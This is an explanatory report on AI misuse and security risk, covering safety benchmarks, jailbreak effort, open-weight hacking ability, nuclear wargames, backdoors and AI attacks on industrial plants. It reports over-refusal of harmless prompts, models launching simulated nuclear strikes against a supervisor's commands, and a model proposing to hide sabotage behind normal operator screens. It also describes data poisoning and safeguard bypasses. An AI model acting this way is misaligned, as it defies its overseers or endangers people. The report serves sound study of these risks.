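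Every harmful prompt comes with four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the reply contains particular pieces of usable information. Three AI models judge each question, and the majority answer counts. If the answer is "yes" to two questions out of five, the reply scores 40. The model's *risk score*, from 0 to 100, is the average over all the harmful prompts. Its *over-refusal score* is the percentage of harmless prompts that it refuses. Lower is better on both. Both scores are needed because a model that refused everything would get a risk score of 0.

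The first results, from 2025, were far apart:

| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8 |
| o1 | 21.69 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.06 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the safest of these models by risk score, but it refused more than a fifth of the harmless requests. OpenAI's o1 was modestly riskier but refused far fewer of them.

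These models are now old, and the best risk score on Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard, which also uses private prompts, has since fallen to 8.24. Two models from 2026, Muse Spark and Claude Opus 4.6 without its extended reasoning, score 20.22 and 20.52, too close to rank given error margins of almost three points. The best protections have improved, but some much newer models do no better than o1 did.

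Like AISI's early safeguard test, FORTRESS sends each request as a single message, so it doesn't measure the effect of persistence. It also can't establish that a reply is correct, so a model could satisfy the judges with confident but wrong answers like those that held people back in the laboratory trial.

AISI measures persistence more directly. By arrangement with AI companies, it records how long its experts need to get past a model's safeguards. They look for a universal jailbreak, meaning an attack that works across many harmful requests. Finding one for biological misuse took 10 minutes of expert time on one system and over seven hours on another released six months later.

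The effort needed to bypass safeguards varies widely between developers, even for recent models. Simple tricks that anyone can find work on some models, while others take many hours of specialist work. The effort also varies by topic. Biology is among the best-defended, and AISI often found it much easier to get harmful help with other topics. This is partly because some companies add monitoring designed for a single kind of misuse, and partly because requests with few innocent uses are easier to block without annoying ordinary users.

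More capable models are not reliably better protected. When AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attack, ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. Resistance seems to depend on how much work the developer put into defences. By December 2025 AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, so the practical question is how much time and skill an attacker needs. A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to break would stop many amateurs, but probably not a government.

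A developer can also vary the protections by customer. In 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, blocks high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 lacks those blocks and is available only to a few trusted partners. Tests of Fable 5's safeguards therefore don't apply to Mythos 5, whose protection depends on Anthropic choosing those partners well.

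### Why open-weight models change the problem

All of these protections depend on the developer running the model. Users of an open-weight model can switch off any separate monitoring and train away the refusals. The developer can't fix a weakness in copies that people have already downloaded. One possible defence is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. AISI sees early evidence that this works but does not yet know how precise or effective it would be in practice.

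The danger of an open-weight model therefore depends on what it knows and what people can do with it, and testers don't need to treat its willingness to help as a separate condition. A capability test of a closed model also helps forecast the abilities of open models, because an open model with similar abilities will probably follow.

In hacking, the four-to-seven-month delay AISI found is longer for full attacks than for narrow tasks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes AISI's finding that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, got as far through a simulated company network as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) looked at cyber skills more broadly in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and judged the model similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

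A week after CAISI's assessment came out, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that it had 2.8 trillion parameters and might rival the best American systems. A joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it was clearly behind them at hacking. On the same simulated network, which has a 32-step attack path, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models.

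In a second test, models tried to turn 41 known flaws in browser software into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, the ability to run any code the attacker chooses on the target, while the leading models achieved it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

In one of its ten attempts at the network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The agencies concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself if someone directed it and gave it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-run company would be a harder target. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The agencies had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions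 of those models have safeguards.

The agencies called their findings preliminary because they could run only a few tests on Kimi K3 while Moonshot AI still held the weights. TechInformed reports that the company later released the weights. Just Security notes that Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to receive its own assessment from AISI, so governments have had little practice testing the models they are least able to control.

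A delay of a few months is useful only if defenders use it. AISI calls it an adaptation buffer, during which software companies can fix flaws and governments can strengthen other protections. But careful studies can take months to appear. The laboratory trial with 153 novices ended in August 2025, and its results were published the following February. AISI's estimate of the delay is for hacking, but if the delay is similar in biology, open models could have caught up with the tested models before anyone outside had read the findings. METR's proposal for trials every six months depends on a company being able to tighten its safeguards after a worrying result, which is impossible once the model's weights are public.

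### How likely is misuse?

A model might meet all four conditions and still play no part in an attack, because attackers have other tools and plans. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides the assessment of likely misuse into plausibility, performance and observed use.

*Plausibility* means that the model can do the harmful thing at least once. Testers usually check this by red-teaming, but a failed attempt is weak evidence that the model can't do it, because a better prompt or an extra tool might bring out an ability they missed. Goldstein and Sastry therefore suggest a safety margin, in which testers treat the misuse as plausible if a model comes close.

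*Performance* means how well, how reliably and how cheaply the model does a task, compared with what attackers already have. In a 2023 exercise, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got chatbots to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. The exercise impressed policymakers and showed that it was plausible for chatbots to help an attacker. But it did not compare the chatbots with a search engine, so it left open whether they gave an attacker any advantage.

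*Observed use* means who actually uses the model, for what purpose, and how often. Expectations about this are often wrong. In the 1980s American officials feared that publishing encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into US networks, but the problem that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide. Similarly, a terrorist group might ignore a model's knowledge of chemistry and use it to plan travel and communications.

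In the framework's terms, testers have shown plausibility for biological weapons, and the uplift trials give mixed evidence on performance. There is almost no evidence on observed use. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reported in February 2026 that no real AI-enabled biological attack had happened. This is only mildly reassuring, because attackers hide their work, and how they used last year's models may not predict how they will use next year's. Open-weight models make observation harder, because no company can see how people use them.

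Goldstein and Sastry acknowledge that their method covers only the misuses someone has thought of. They also wrote mainly about people using models, before agents could do much of the work themselves.

The strongest objection to relying on capability scores is that building a weapon takes many steps. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera gives the example of seven steps that each have a 50% chance of success, which leaves about a 0.8% chance that all seven work. A model that made one step certain would only double that, to about 1.6%. By this reasoning, a model that scores very well on virology questions adds little to the risk, because someone still has to obtain materials, grow an organism, keep it stable and spread it.

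By the same arithmetic, though, a model that raised the chance of success at every step from 50% to 70% would raise the chance of completing all seven to about 8%, ten times as high. Small gains at many steps are roughly what Hong and colleagues saw, though their trial covered only a few of the steps a weapon would need. Attackers can also repeat a step that fails, or pay a commercial laboratory to do part of the work. Olvera is right that a test score overstates what a lone novice could do, but the argument is weaker for a trained team, which starts with better odds at each step.

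Motive also keeps attacks rare. Few people want to commit mass murder, and those who do seldom have the expertise. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that AI will give it to them. Capability tests can't measure how many such people there are, but they could show when a model has become useful to them, if testers knew what signs to look for. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* warns that these signs are harder to identify in biology than in hacking, where experts had discussed the important milestones for years. Even after a test has found a biological capability, governments might disagree about whether it is dangerous.

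## What are the risks when armed forces and governments rely on models?

A model can also endanger national security without a hostile user, when a government relies on it for advice. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues point out in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But models may still shape the assessments and options those humans see. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Elbaum and Panter give the example of a staff officer who feeds a model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. The model might recommend something too aggressive, or its advice might vary with the country it is advising. An enemy might also have tampered with it.

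### How a simulated crisis works

Nobody can test a model in a real nuclear crisis, so researchers use wargames, in which players take the roles of governments and respond to one another. In an early example, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), eight copies of the same model each ran an invented country, whose history and goals were simplified versions of real ones. A game lasted 14 turns, each representing a day. On each turn, a model wrote down its private reasoning and chose up to three actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. It could also send messages. A separate model then described the consequences.

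The researchers measured how far each country had escalated by scoring each of its actions, from −2 for moves such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear strike. A single nuclear strike can therefore dominate an average.

All five models escalated, and most did so even in games that began without a conflict. They built up weapons in response to one another and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base was the worst, and it was the only model not trained on human feedback to follow instructions and avoid harm. The team's policy brief, *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), takes this as a sign that such training matters. But the most alarming results came from a model unlike those that companies normally release.

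Elbaum and Panter repeated part of the experiment with one small open-weight model. Adding fewer than 50 words to ask the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average score from 6.37 to 2.76. Making its choices less random also helped. They conclude that calls to restrict models in national security are premature.

One model in one scenario is limited evidence for that conclusion, especially as the researchers did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their other goals. Models may also fail to follow instructions when it matters most. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 newer models, in which better reasoning did not reduce the danger and models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands.

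### Nuclear crises between newer models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games between Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, totalling 329 turns. Each game had two invented superpowers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models chose from a ladder of 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then announced a planned action and privately chose its real one, so it could bluff. Both sides moved at once. Nuclear-level actions had a 5–15% chance of going further than the model had chosen, and its rival could not tell that this was an accident.

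In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield rather than for destroying an enemy's homeland. The table shows how often each model reached each level.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
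| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played 12 games against rivals and both sides of one game against itself, so a single result changes its percentages by about seven points. GPT-5.2's figure for all-out war is also misleading because, in both cases, the model had chosen a less extreme action that an accident escalated to all-out war. Gemini was the only model that chose all-out war deliberately.

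Time pressure seemed to change GPT-5.2's behaviour. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. A tester who had used only the scenarios without deadlines would have thought GPT-5.2 much more restrained than it proved to be.

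Even when they were losing, the models never chose any of the ladder's eight options for giving ground, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks.

The rules probably explain part of this. On each turn, the side that took the more forceful action generally gained territory, and the models could see the results of earlier turns. A player who wants to win such a game has good reason to escalate. A real government would also have to consider its own dead, its allies and what happens after the crisis.

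### How models compare with human experts

To judge whether a model is too aggressive, we need to know what people would do in its place. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same wargame to 48 teams, made up of 214 national security experts, and to three OpenAI models. Each model simulated a whole team's discussion.

The game was about a confrontation near Taiwan between an American aircraft carrier group and many small Chinese militia boats. Players first advised the US president on when to open fire and how to use a new AI-enabled weapon. The weapon then misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the players had to recommend a response.

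Of the 21 possible actions over the two rounds, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose ten, and GPT-4o chose nine. The models' choices were not always more aggressive than the experts'. In the first round, the models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon do the targeting.

Other results suggest that the models were poor substitutes for a team of advisers. Adding the president's instructions, which included avoiding an escalating crisis, made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire at Chinese vessels. Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or every member as an aggressive sociopath, did not significantly change the choices. The simulated advisers also rarely disagreed, even when told to discuss their differences, so a government that used such a simulation to anticipate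 a divided cabinet would get a false consensus.

These models are now old, and neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had human players for comparison, so we don't know whether current models are more aggressive than experts would be in the newer tests.

### Do the models treat it as a game?

Models may act differently in a simulated conflict than in a real one, just as people who launch missiles in a board game would not necessarily do so in office. Rivera and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by telling the models that their actions would have real consequences and by not mentioning a simulation. But the countries were named after colours, which may have revealed that the scenario was simulated.

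Lamparth and colleagues stressed to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that the players were only role-playing as military decision-makers, and the results did not change. This is weak evidence, because both versions made clear that the models were simulating a wargame. Payne answers a slightly different objection, that the Cold War setting led the models to imitate history. He points out that the three models behaved very differently in the same setting. That makes simple imitation less likely, but all three could still have been playing to win a game.

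The evidence is clearer that framing affects how models respond. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer direct questions about using nuclear weapons, but all nine models took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game.

In this game, only one country had nuclear weapons, and launching them guaranteed victory. The prompt did not mention civilians or ethics. Even when the nuclear country was winning easily without them, GPT-5.2 and three other models launched them in every English-language run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched them in 40% of its English runs and none of its Japanese ones.

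Rates of escalation may be high because abstract games hide the moral costs of war. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) recounts that the political scientist John Emery proposed this explanation for earlier computer-assisted wargames. Touchent's results fit it. In those English runs, Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 cases where its reasoning used moral language and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. This is only a correlation, since the model produced its reasoning and its decision together.

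The objection is therefore a good reason not to read these percentages as forecasts of a real crisis, but a weaker reason to dismiss the tests. Planners want models for wargames and hypothetical scenarios, where the model is supposed to work with fiction. A model that behaves differently when it classifies a scenario as an exercise might also misclassify a real briefing as one.

### Bias that no single answer reveals

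An official who asks a model for advice usually sees one answer, which may look sensible. The official cannot tell from that answer whether the model would have advised another country differently in the same position.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, built a test of the foreign policy advice that models give. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) has 400 scenarios about escalation, military intervention, cooperation and alliances. In each scenario, the model advises a named country and chooses from a fixed set of responses. The scenarios have no correct answers, so researchers compare the choices of different models and check whether those choices shift when the country changes.

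Elbaum and Panter summarise results for seven models. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and models were most aggressive when they played the United States or the United Kingdom. Two ministries using different models could therefore receive quite different advice about the same crisis.

In 2026 CSIS and the AI company Scale AI extended the approach to nuclear policy. Jensen and colleagues gave eight models 151 scenarios, varying which country had the main role. They asked each version five times and shuffled the answers, which produced about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force.

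The share of nuclear recommendations ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all were threats, and no model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2% of its answers. These results are hard to compare with those of Payne's games, which look much less safe. Jensen and colleagues asked for single decisions, whereas Payne's players had many turns in which to cross the nuclear threshold and an opponent pressing them to do so.

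On average, models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. In the earlier benchmark, by contrast, models were most aggressive on behalf of the United States, but that benchmark covered older models and a wider range of decisions.

Some of these differences may be good advice. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and a competent adviser would know that. Jensen and colleagues therefore do not call the differences bias, which would require a neutral standard. A government could still use the results to decide which recommendations need a second opinion.

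The models also gave inconsistent answers to the same prompt. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did this for 42% of prompts, so an official who asked it once might get a recommendation to make a nuclear threat and never learn that asking again could have produced a milder one.

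Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it refused to cooperate with arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven models. The question format may exaggerate this, because models could only choose to cooperate or refuse. When the researchers added "none of the above" as an option to a sample of the arms control questions, models chose it 14 times out of 24, and each time they proposed cooperating with conditions.

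The evidence is mixed on whether a model's country of origin predicts its advice. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulates a dispute between allies over Greenland, finds that Chinese models escalate differently from Western ones, but Jensen and colleagues found Chinese models at both ends of their range. All eight models in the Greenland simulation escalated more when the prompt's wording primed them to think about coercion.

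### Backdoors and secret loyalties

These differences probably arose from ordinary training, but an enemy could also introduce a bias on purpose. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of tampering. Sabotage makes a model less capable, which ordinary performance tests can often detect. Subversion makes a model serve the attacker while it appears to work normally.

A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on. For example, a coding model might write secure software until a certain phrase appears in its input, then start adding security flaws. A model with a *secret loyalty* would pursue an attacker's interests in any situation, without needing a trigger, perhaps by playing down a rival's strength in an intelligence report and slanting a policy paper.

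The most likely way to tamper with a model is to plant harmful examples in its training data. Researchers at Anthropic found that 250 documents were enough to put a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The number needed hardly grew with model size, though frontier models are much larger than any they tested. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and that text later let users get past R1's safeguards.

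Both examples concern backdoors. Secret loyalties are more speculative. Banerjee and Aarne thought that models at the time lacked the necessary abilities, but they expected that to change soon.

A backdoor is hard to find because testers would have to guess the trigger. A secretly loyal model could be even harder to catch if it detected that it was being tested and behaved well. Companies have some commercial reason to look for tampering, but Banerjee and Aarne argue that market incentives alone won't lead to enough research.

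One proposal is for the US government to organise red-team exercises with frontier AI companies. Teams from the intelligence agencies would test the security of the companies' infrastructure, and private security firms would try to poison frontier models.

When auditors examine a model and find nothing, either the model is clean or they missed something, and an ordinary audit cannot show which. If a red team plants a backdoor during such an exercise, everyone can later check whether the auditors found it. Success would still be little evidence that the auditors could detect kinds of tampering the red team had not tried. The companies would also need a good deal of trust to let government hackers test the systems that hold their most valuable secrets.

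### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Trust between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, broke down in 2026 as they negotiated over a contract worth up to $200 million. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026), Anthropic wanted to keep its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons, because it considered both uses unsafe. The Pentagon replied that it must be free to put technology it has bought to any lawful use, and that a private supplier should not dictate military operations.

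On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued in two courts.

Judge Rita Lin, in California, temporarily blocked the designation on 26 March. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reported, citing the *Washington Post*, that the military was still using Claude at the time to support its bombing campaign in Iran. This shows how hard it can be for an armed force to stop using a model after building it into its systems.

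The government argued that Anthropic might keep backdoor access to Claude after deployment, and that the company's hostile comments in the press made it untrustworthy. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Judge Lin rejected both arguments in her final ruling on 27 August. She found that Anthropic had no such access and that the government had punished it for criticism. She also noted that Hegseth had proposed forcing the company to supply its technology days before he labelled it a risk, and that officials were still discussing work with its Mythos model.

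A federal appeals court in Washington, however, ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September, by two votes to one, in a case about a separate designation under a different rule. The Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but considered them irrelevant. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would change the model to refuse work the Pentagon believed its contract allowed.

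The two courts were worried about different things. Lin looked for evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its model and found none, while the appeals judges accepted that a supplier's openly stated limits could themselves be a risk to a military customer. An integrity exercise might help answer Lin's question, but it could not settle who should decide what a military model refuses to do.

The September ruling allows the Pentagon to continue removing Claude from its systems and forbidding contractors to use Anthropic's products in their work for the department. The ruling does not bar the rest of the federal government from using them. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering a further appeal.

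## Can AI agents attack power, water and factory control systems?

A hostile government can do serious damage to a rival by attacking the power stations, waterworks and factories that civilians depend on. In laboratory tests, AI agents have broken into industrial networks and moved machinery. Intruders in Mexico used AI to look for a way into a water utility's control systems but failed to get in.

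### From the office to the machinery

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and robot arms. The simplest are programmable logic controllers, small computers that read sensors and switch motors or valves on and off. Operators monitor and control the whole plant through software called SCADA.

A company's office network handles email, accounts and web browsing, so it has far more contact with the outside world than the plant does. Well-run companies divide their networks into zones and block all traffic between zones except what they have explicitly allowed, a rule that Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* traces to an international standard for industrial security. The separation is rarely complete, because managers want production figures and engineers want to adjust equipment remotely. An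 intruder therefore usually breaks into the office network first and then looks for a computer that is allowed to communicate with the plant. In a hacking competition described in DNV's *Hacking competition points to AI potential in industrial cyber security*, contestants likewise had to break into a simulated port's office system before they could reach its equipment.

An intruder inside the plant may find it easy to stop a machine, since many controllers don't check who sent a command, but causing lasting damage usually takes engineering knowledge. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reviews recent attacks and concludes that the few that reached machinery differed mainly in how well the attackers understood it. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky called many of the attempts "timid, lazy, or clumsy".

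Attackers would be more dangerous if a model supplied the knowledge they lack. CSET's older report *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* predicted that machine learning would help advanced attackers model an industrial process but would not make less sophisticated attackers more capable. Agents that can research unfamiliar equipment and write their own tools make that prediction less likely to hold.

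Clumsy attackers can do harm too. In one recent case, an intruder wiped a controller's configuration. Industrial systems can react badly to unexpected traffic, so even a failed attack may halt a plant, as Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka saldırı planlarında başarılı hale geldi* points out.

### How testers score an attack

Testing an agent on a working power station would be irresponsible, so testers use cyber ranges. Some contain real machinery. For a NATO exercise in 2026, the SANS Institute, a security training body, built one with close to 70 industrial devices and 100 virtual computers, according to Computer Weekly's *Sans Institute preps live systems for Nato cyber exercise*. Sixteen human teams had to keep the power on while others attacked. AISI's first ranges were simpler, simulated networks with known weaknesses and no defenders, which made it practical to run the same attack many times with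 different models.

AISI's "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it once in ten attempts. The agent starts inside a company network of about 20 computers and must reach a protected database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps form nine milestones, such as stealing a password or moving to another part of the network. An agent can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

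Testers report the average number of steps an agent completes and the share of runs in which it finishes the attack, and these can give different impressions. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps but never finished, while Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished three times in ten. An agent that completes half the steps may have overcome much less than half the difficulty, and an unfinished attack may be of no use to the attacker.

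Step counts also don't show why an agent stopped. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that a stalled agent may lack a particular hacking skill or may be unable to sustain a long plan. A human expert could help an attacker by supplying a missing skill at one step, but would have to supervise the whole attack if the agent couldn't sustain the plan.

### The Cooling Tower range

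AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it in April, getting stuck in the office-network part, so the test showed almost nothing about the model's ability to attack industrial equipment.

A later version of the same model did better. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that it had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so. It also finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that the first results came from an early internal version, while the stronger version went to participants in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders. Test results for one version of a model can therefore be out of date for a later version with the same name.

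Three successes in ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the model's true success rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, only about one in 40 sets of ten attempts would produce three or more successes. If it were 65%, three or fewer would be equally rare. The result shows that the model can complete the attack, but not whether it usually succeeds or fails.

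Even at the low end of that range, a 7% chance per attempt, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Staff at a real plant might notice the first failure and shut the intruder out, but Cooling Tower had nobody to do that.

The table gives the main results from AISI's ranges, with the 95% interval that follows from each count.

| Range | Published in 2026 | Model | Completed attacks | 95% interval |
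|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April | Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | May | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| The Last Ones | May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Cooling Tower | May | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

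The later Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones twice as often as Cooling Tower, the industrial range, but the intervals overlap so much that Cooling Tower may be no harder for it.

Zero Energy imitates a fictional company's office and research networks, not a power plant, despite its name. It has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building it and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every run, at a median cost of $168, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

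A configuration error let the agents reach internal systems from the start, though they still had no passwords, as Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. AISI will correct the error in later versions. The network had automated protection on its computers but no security team, and AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and some Windows defences (Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists these and other caveats).

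The result still matters for plants, because most attacks on them begin in the office network. Mythos Preview's first failure on Cooling Tower came in the office-network part, and newer models are much better at that kind of work. Zero Energy can't show whether these models have improved as much at the industrial part.

### Tests with industrial equipment

Other researchers have tested models in settings closer to a real plant. In the summer of 2025, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, used Claude Sonnet 4 to attack a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. The aim was to help security teams, who re-create known attacks to find weak points, then repeat them to check whether their fixes worked. The researchers built software that let Claude turn plain-language instructions into a chain of actions, with some of the necessary tools already written.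 They estimated that this cut the time to reconstruct an attack from several weeks to three hours, according to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*.

In one run, a tool for bypassing a Windows security feature failed, and Claude switched to another known method on its own. But the experts had chosen the attack and supplied much of the tooling for it. The three hours therefore show how much a model speeds up specialists, not how much it would help an amateur. The figure of several weeks is an estimate that wasn't based on a timed comparison.

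The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton tested AI models on physical equipment. Its test plant in Virginia had hundreds of devices, including real controllers, a motor drive and a robot arm, on a network divided into office, intermediate and production zones. The models achieved all eight attack objectives the firm had set, according to results published on 6 October 2026. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* reports that one run went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, a model found the robot arm, took administrative control and moved it.

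The models had only the network's boundaries and general directions, with no technical documents. They recovered from mistakes. In one test, a model tried to change what operators saw on their screens but edited the wrong version of the display. When nothing happened, it worked out which version the control room was using and took over the screens. It also found a single gateway with open connections to 14 industrial devices, including every programmable controller it had identified. An attacker with this access could change how the plant ran while the screens showed normal operation. The model proposed doing this, but the test did not involve deceiving a real operator.

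Firewalls and the separation between zones delayed the models or blocked some of their actions. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) reports that a local control setting also prevented a remote motor start. In many cases the models then found another route.

Booz Allen chose both the objectives and the plant, so "eight out of eight" is not a success rate. The models had human approval for every use of a security flaw and every physical action, as Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* stresses. Booz Allen has not named the models, so nobody else can repeat the test exactly.

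The firm also sells protection against such attacks. Earlier in 2026 it published a separate ranking of models' hacking ability, and ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen* reports that it launched a product for misleading AI attackers at the same time. The ranking's own results are a reason for caution. Models scored near the maximum at finding a deliberately planted flaw, but all nine frontier models scored zero on a genuine, previously unseen one, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. The zero is uncertain, because the same passage of the ranking credits Anthropic's models with spotting that flaw.

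Frenos, which sells simulated attacks on industrial networks, tested how well ten AI models could plan attacks on water, power and other industrial systems. It gave the models information about these systems and ran 16,980 tests, of which 2,520 asked for a complete attack plan. The three best commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. The best open-weight model did so in 36.2%.

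A plan rated "workable" could still have serious gaps. Frenos acknowledges that models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have. Yeniçağ also reports "full success" rates of only 17.9% to 31.9% for the three best models. The press accounts don't explain how these rates relate to the figures for workable plans, but if "full success" counts only complete plans, most of the "workable" ones would have needed repair. The models also never had to carry out a plan on real equipment.

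A smaller experiment by Forescout, another security company, shows how much human help some of this work still takes. Its researchers used Claude to adapt a known attack from one industrial controller to another model by the same manufacturer, which took eight and a half hours and cost about $536. ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* reports that Claude followed false leads and wasted time on irrelevant code, and that the researchers repeatedly had to redirect it. Once Claude had control of the device, it wrote several working follow-up attacks within minutes.

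Together these tests cover most of an industrial attack, but each covers only part of one. Frenos tested the plan, the water-plant researchers supplied the tools, and Booz Allen kept a person in charge of each dangerous step. Cooling Tower comes closest to an unaided attack, but it is a seven-step simulation.

### What real attackers have done

The best-documented real case is a series of hacks of Mexican government organisations in 2025 and 2026, including the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area. The industrial security firm Dragos found that the attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to explore networks, write tools and try stolen or guessed passwords. According to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*, one AI-generated toolkit had 17,000 lines of code.

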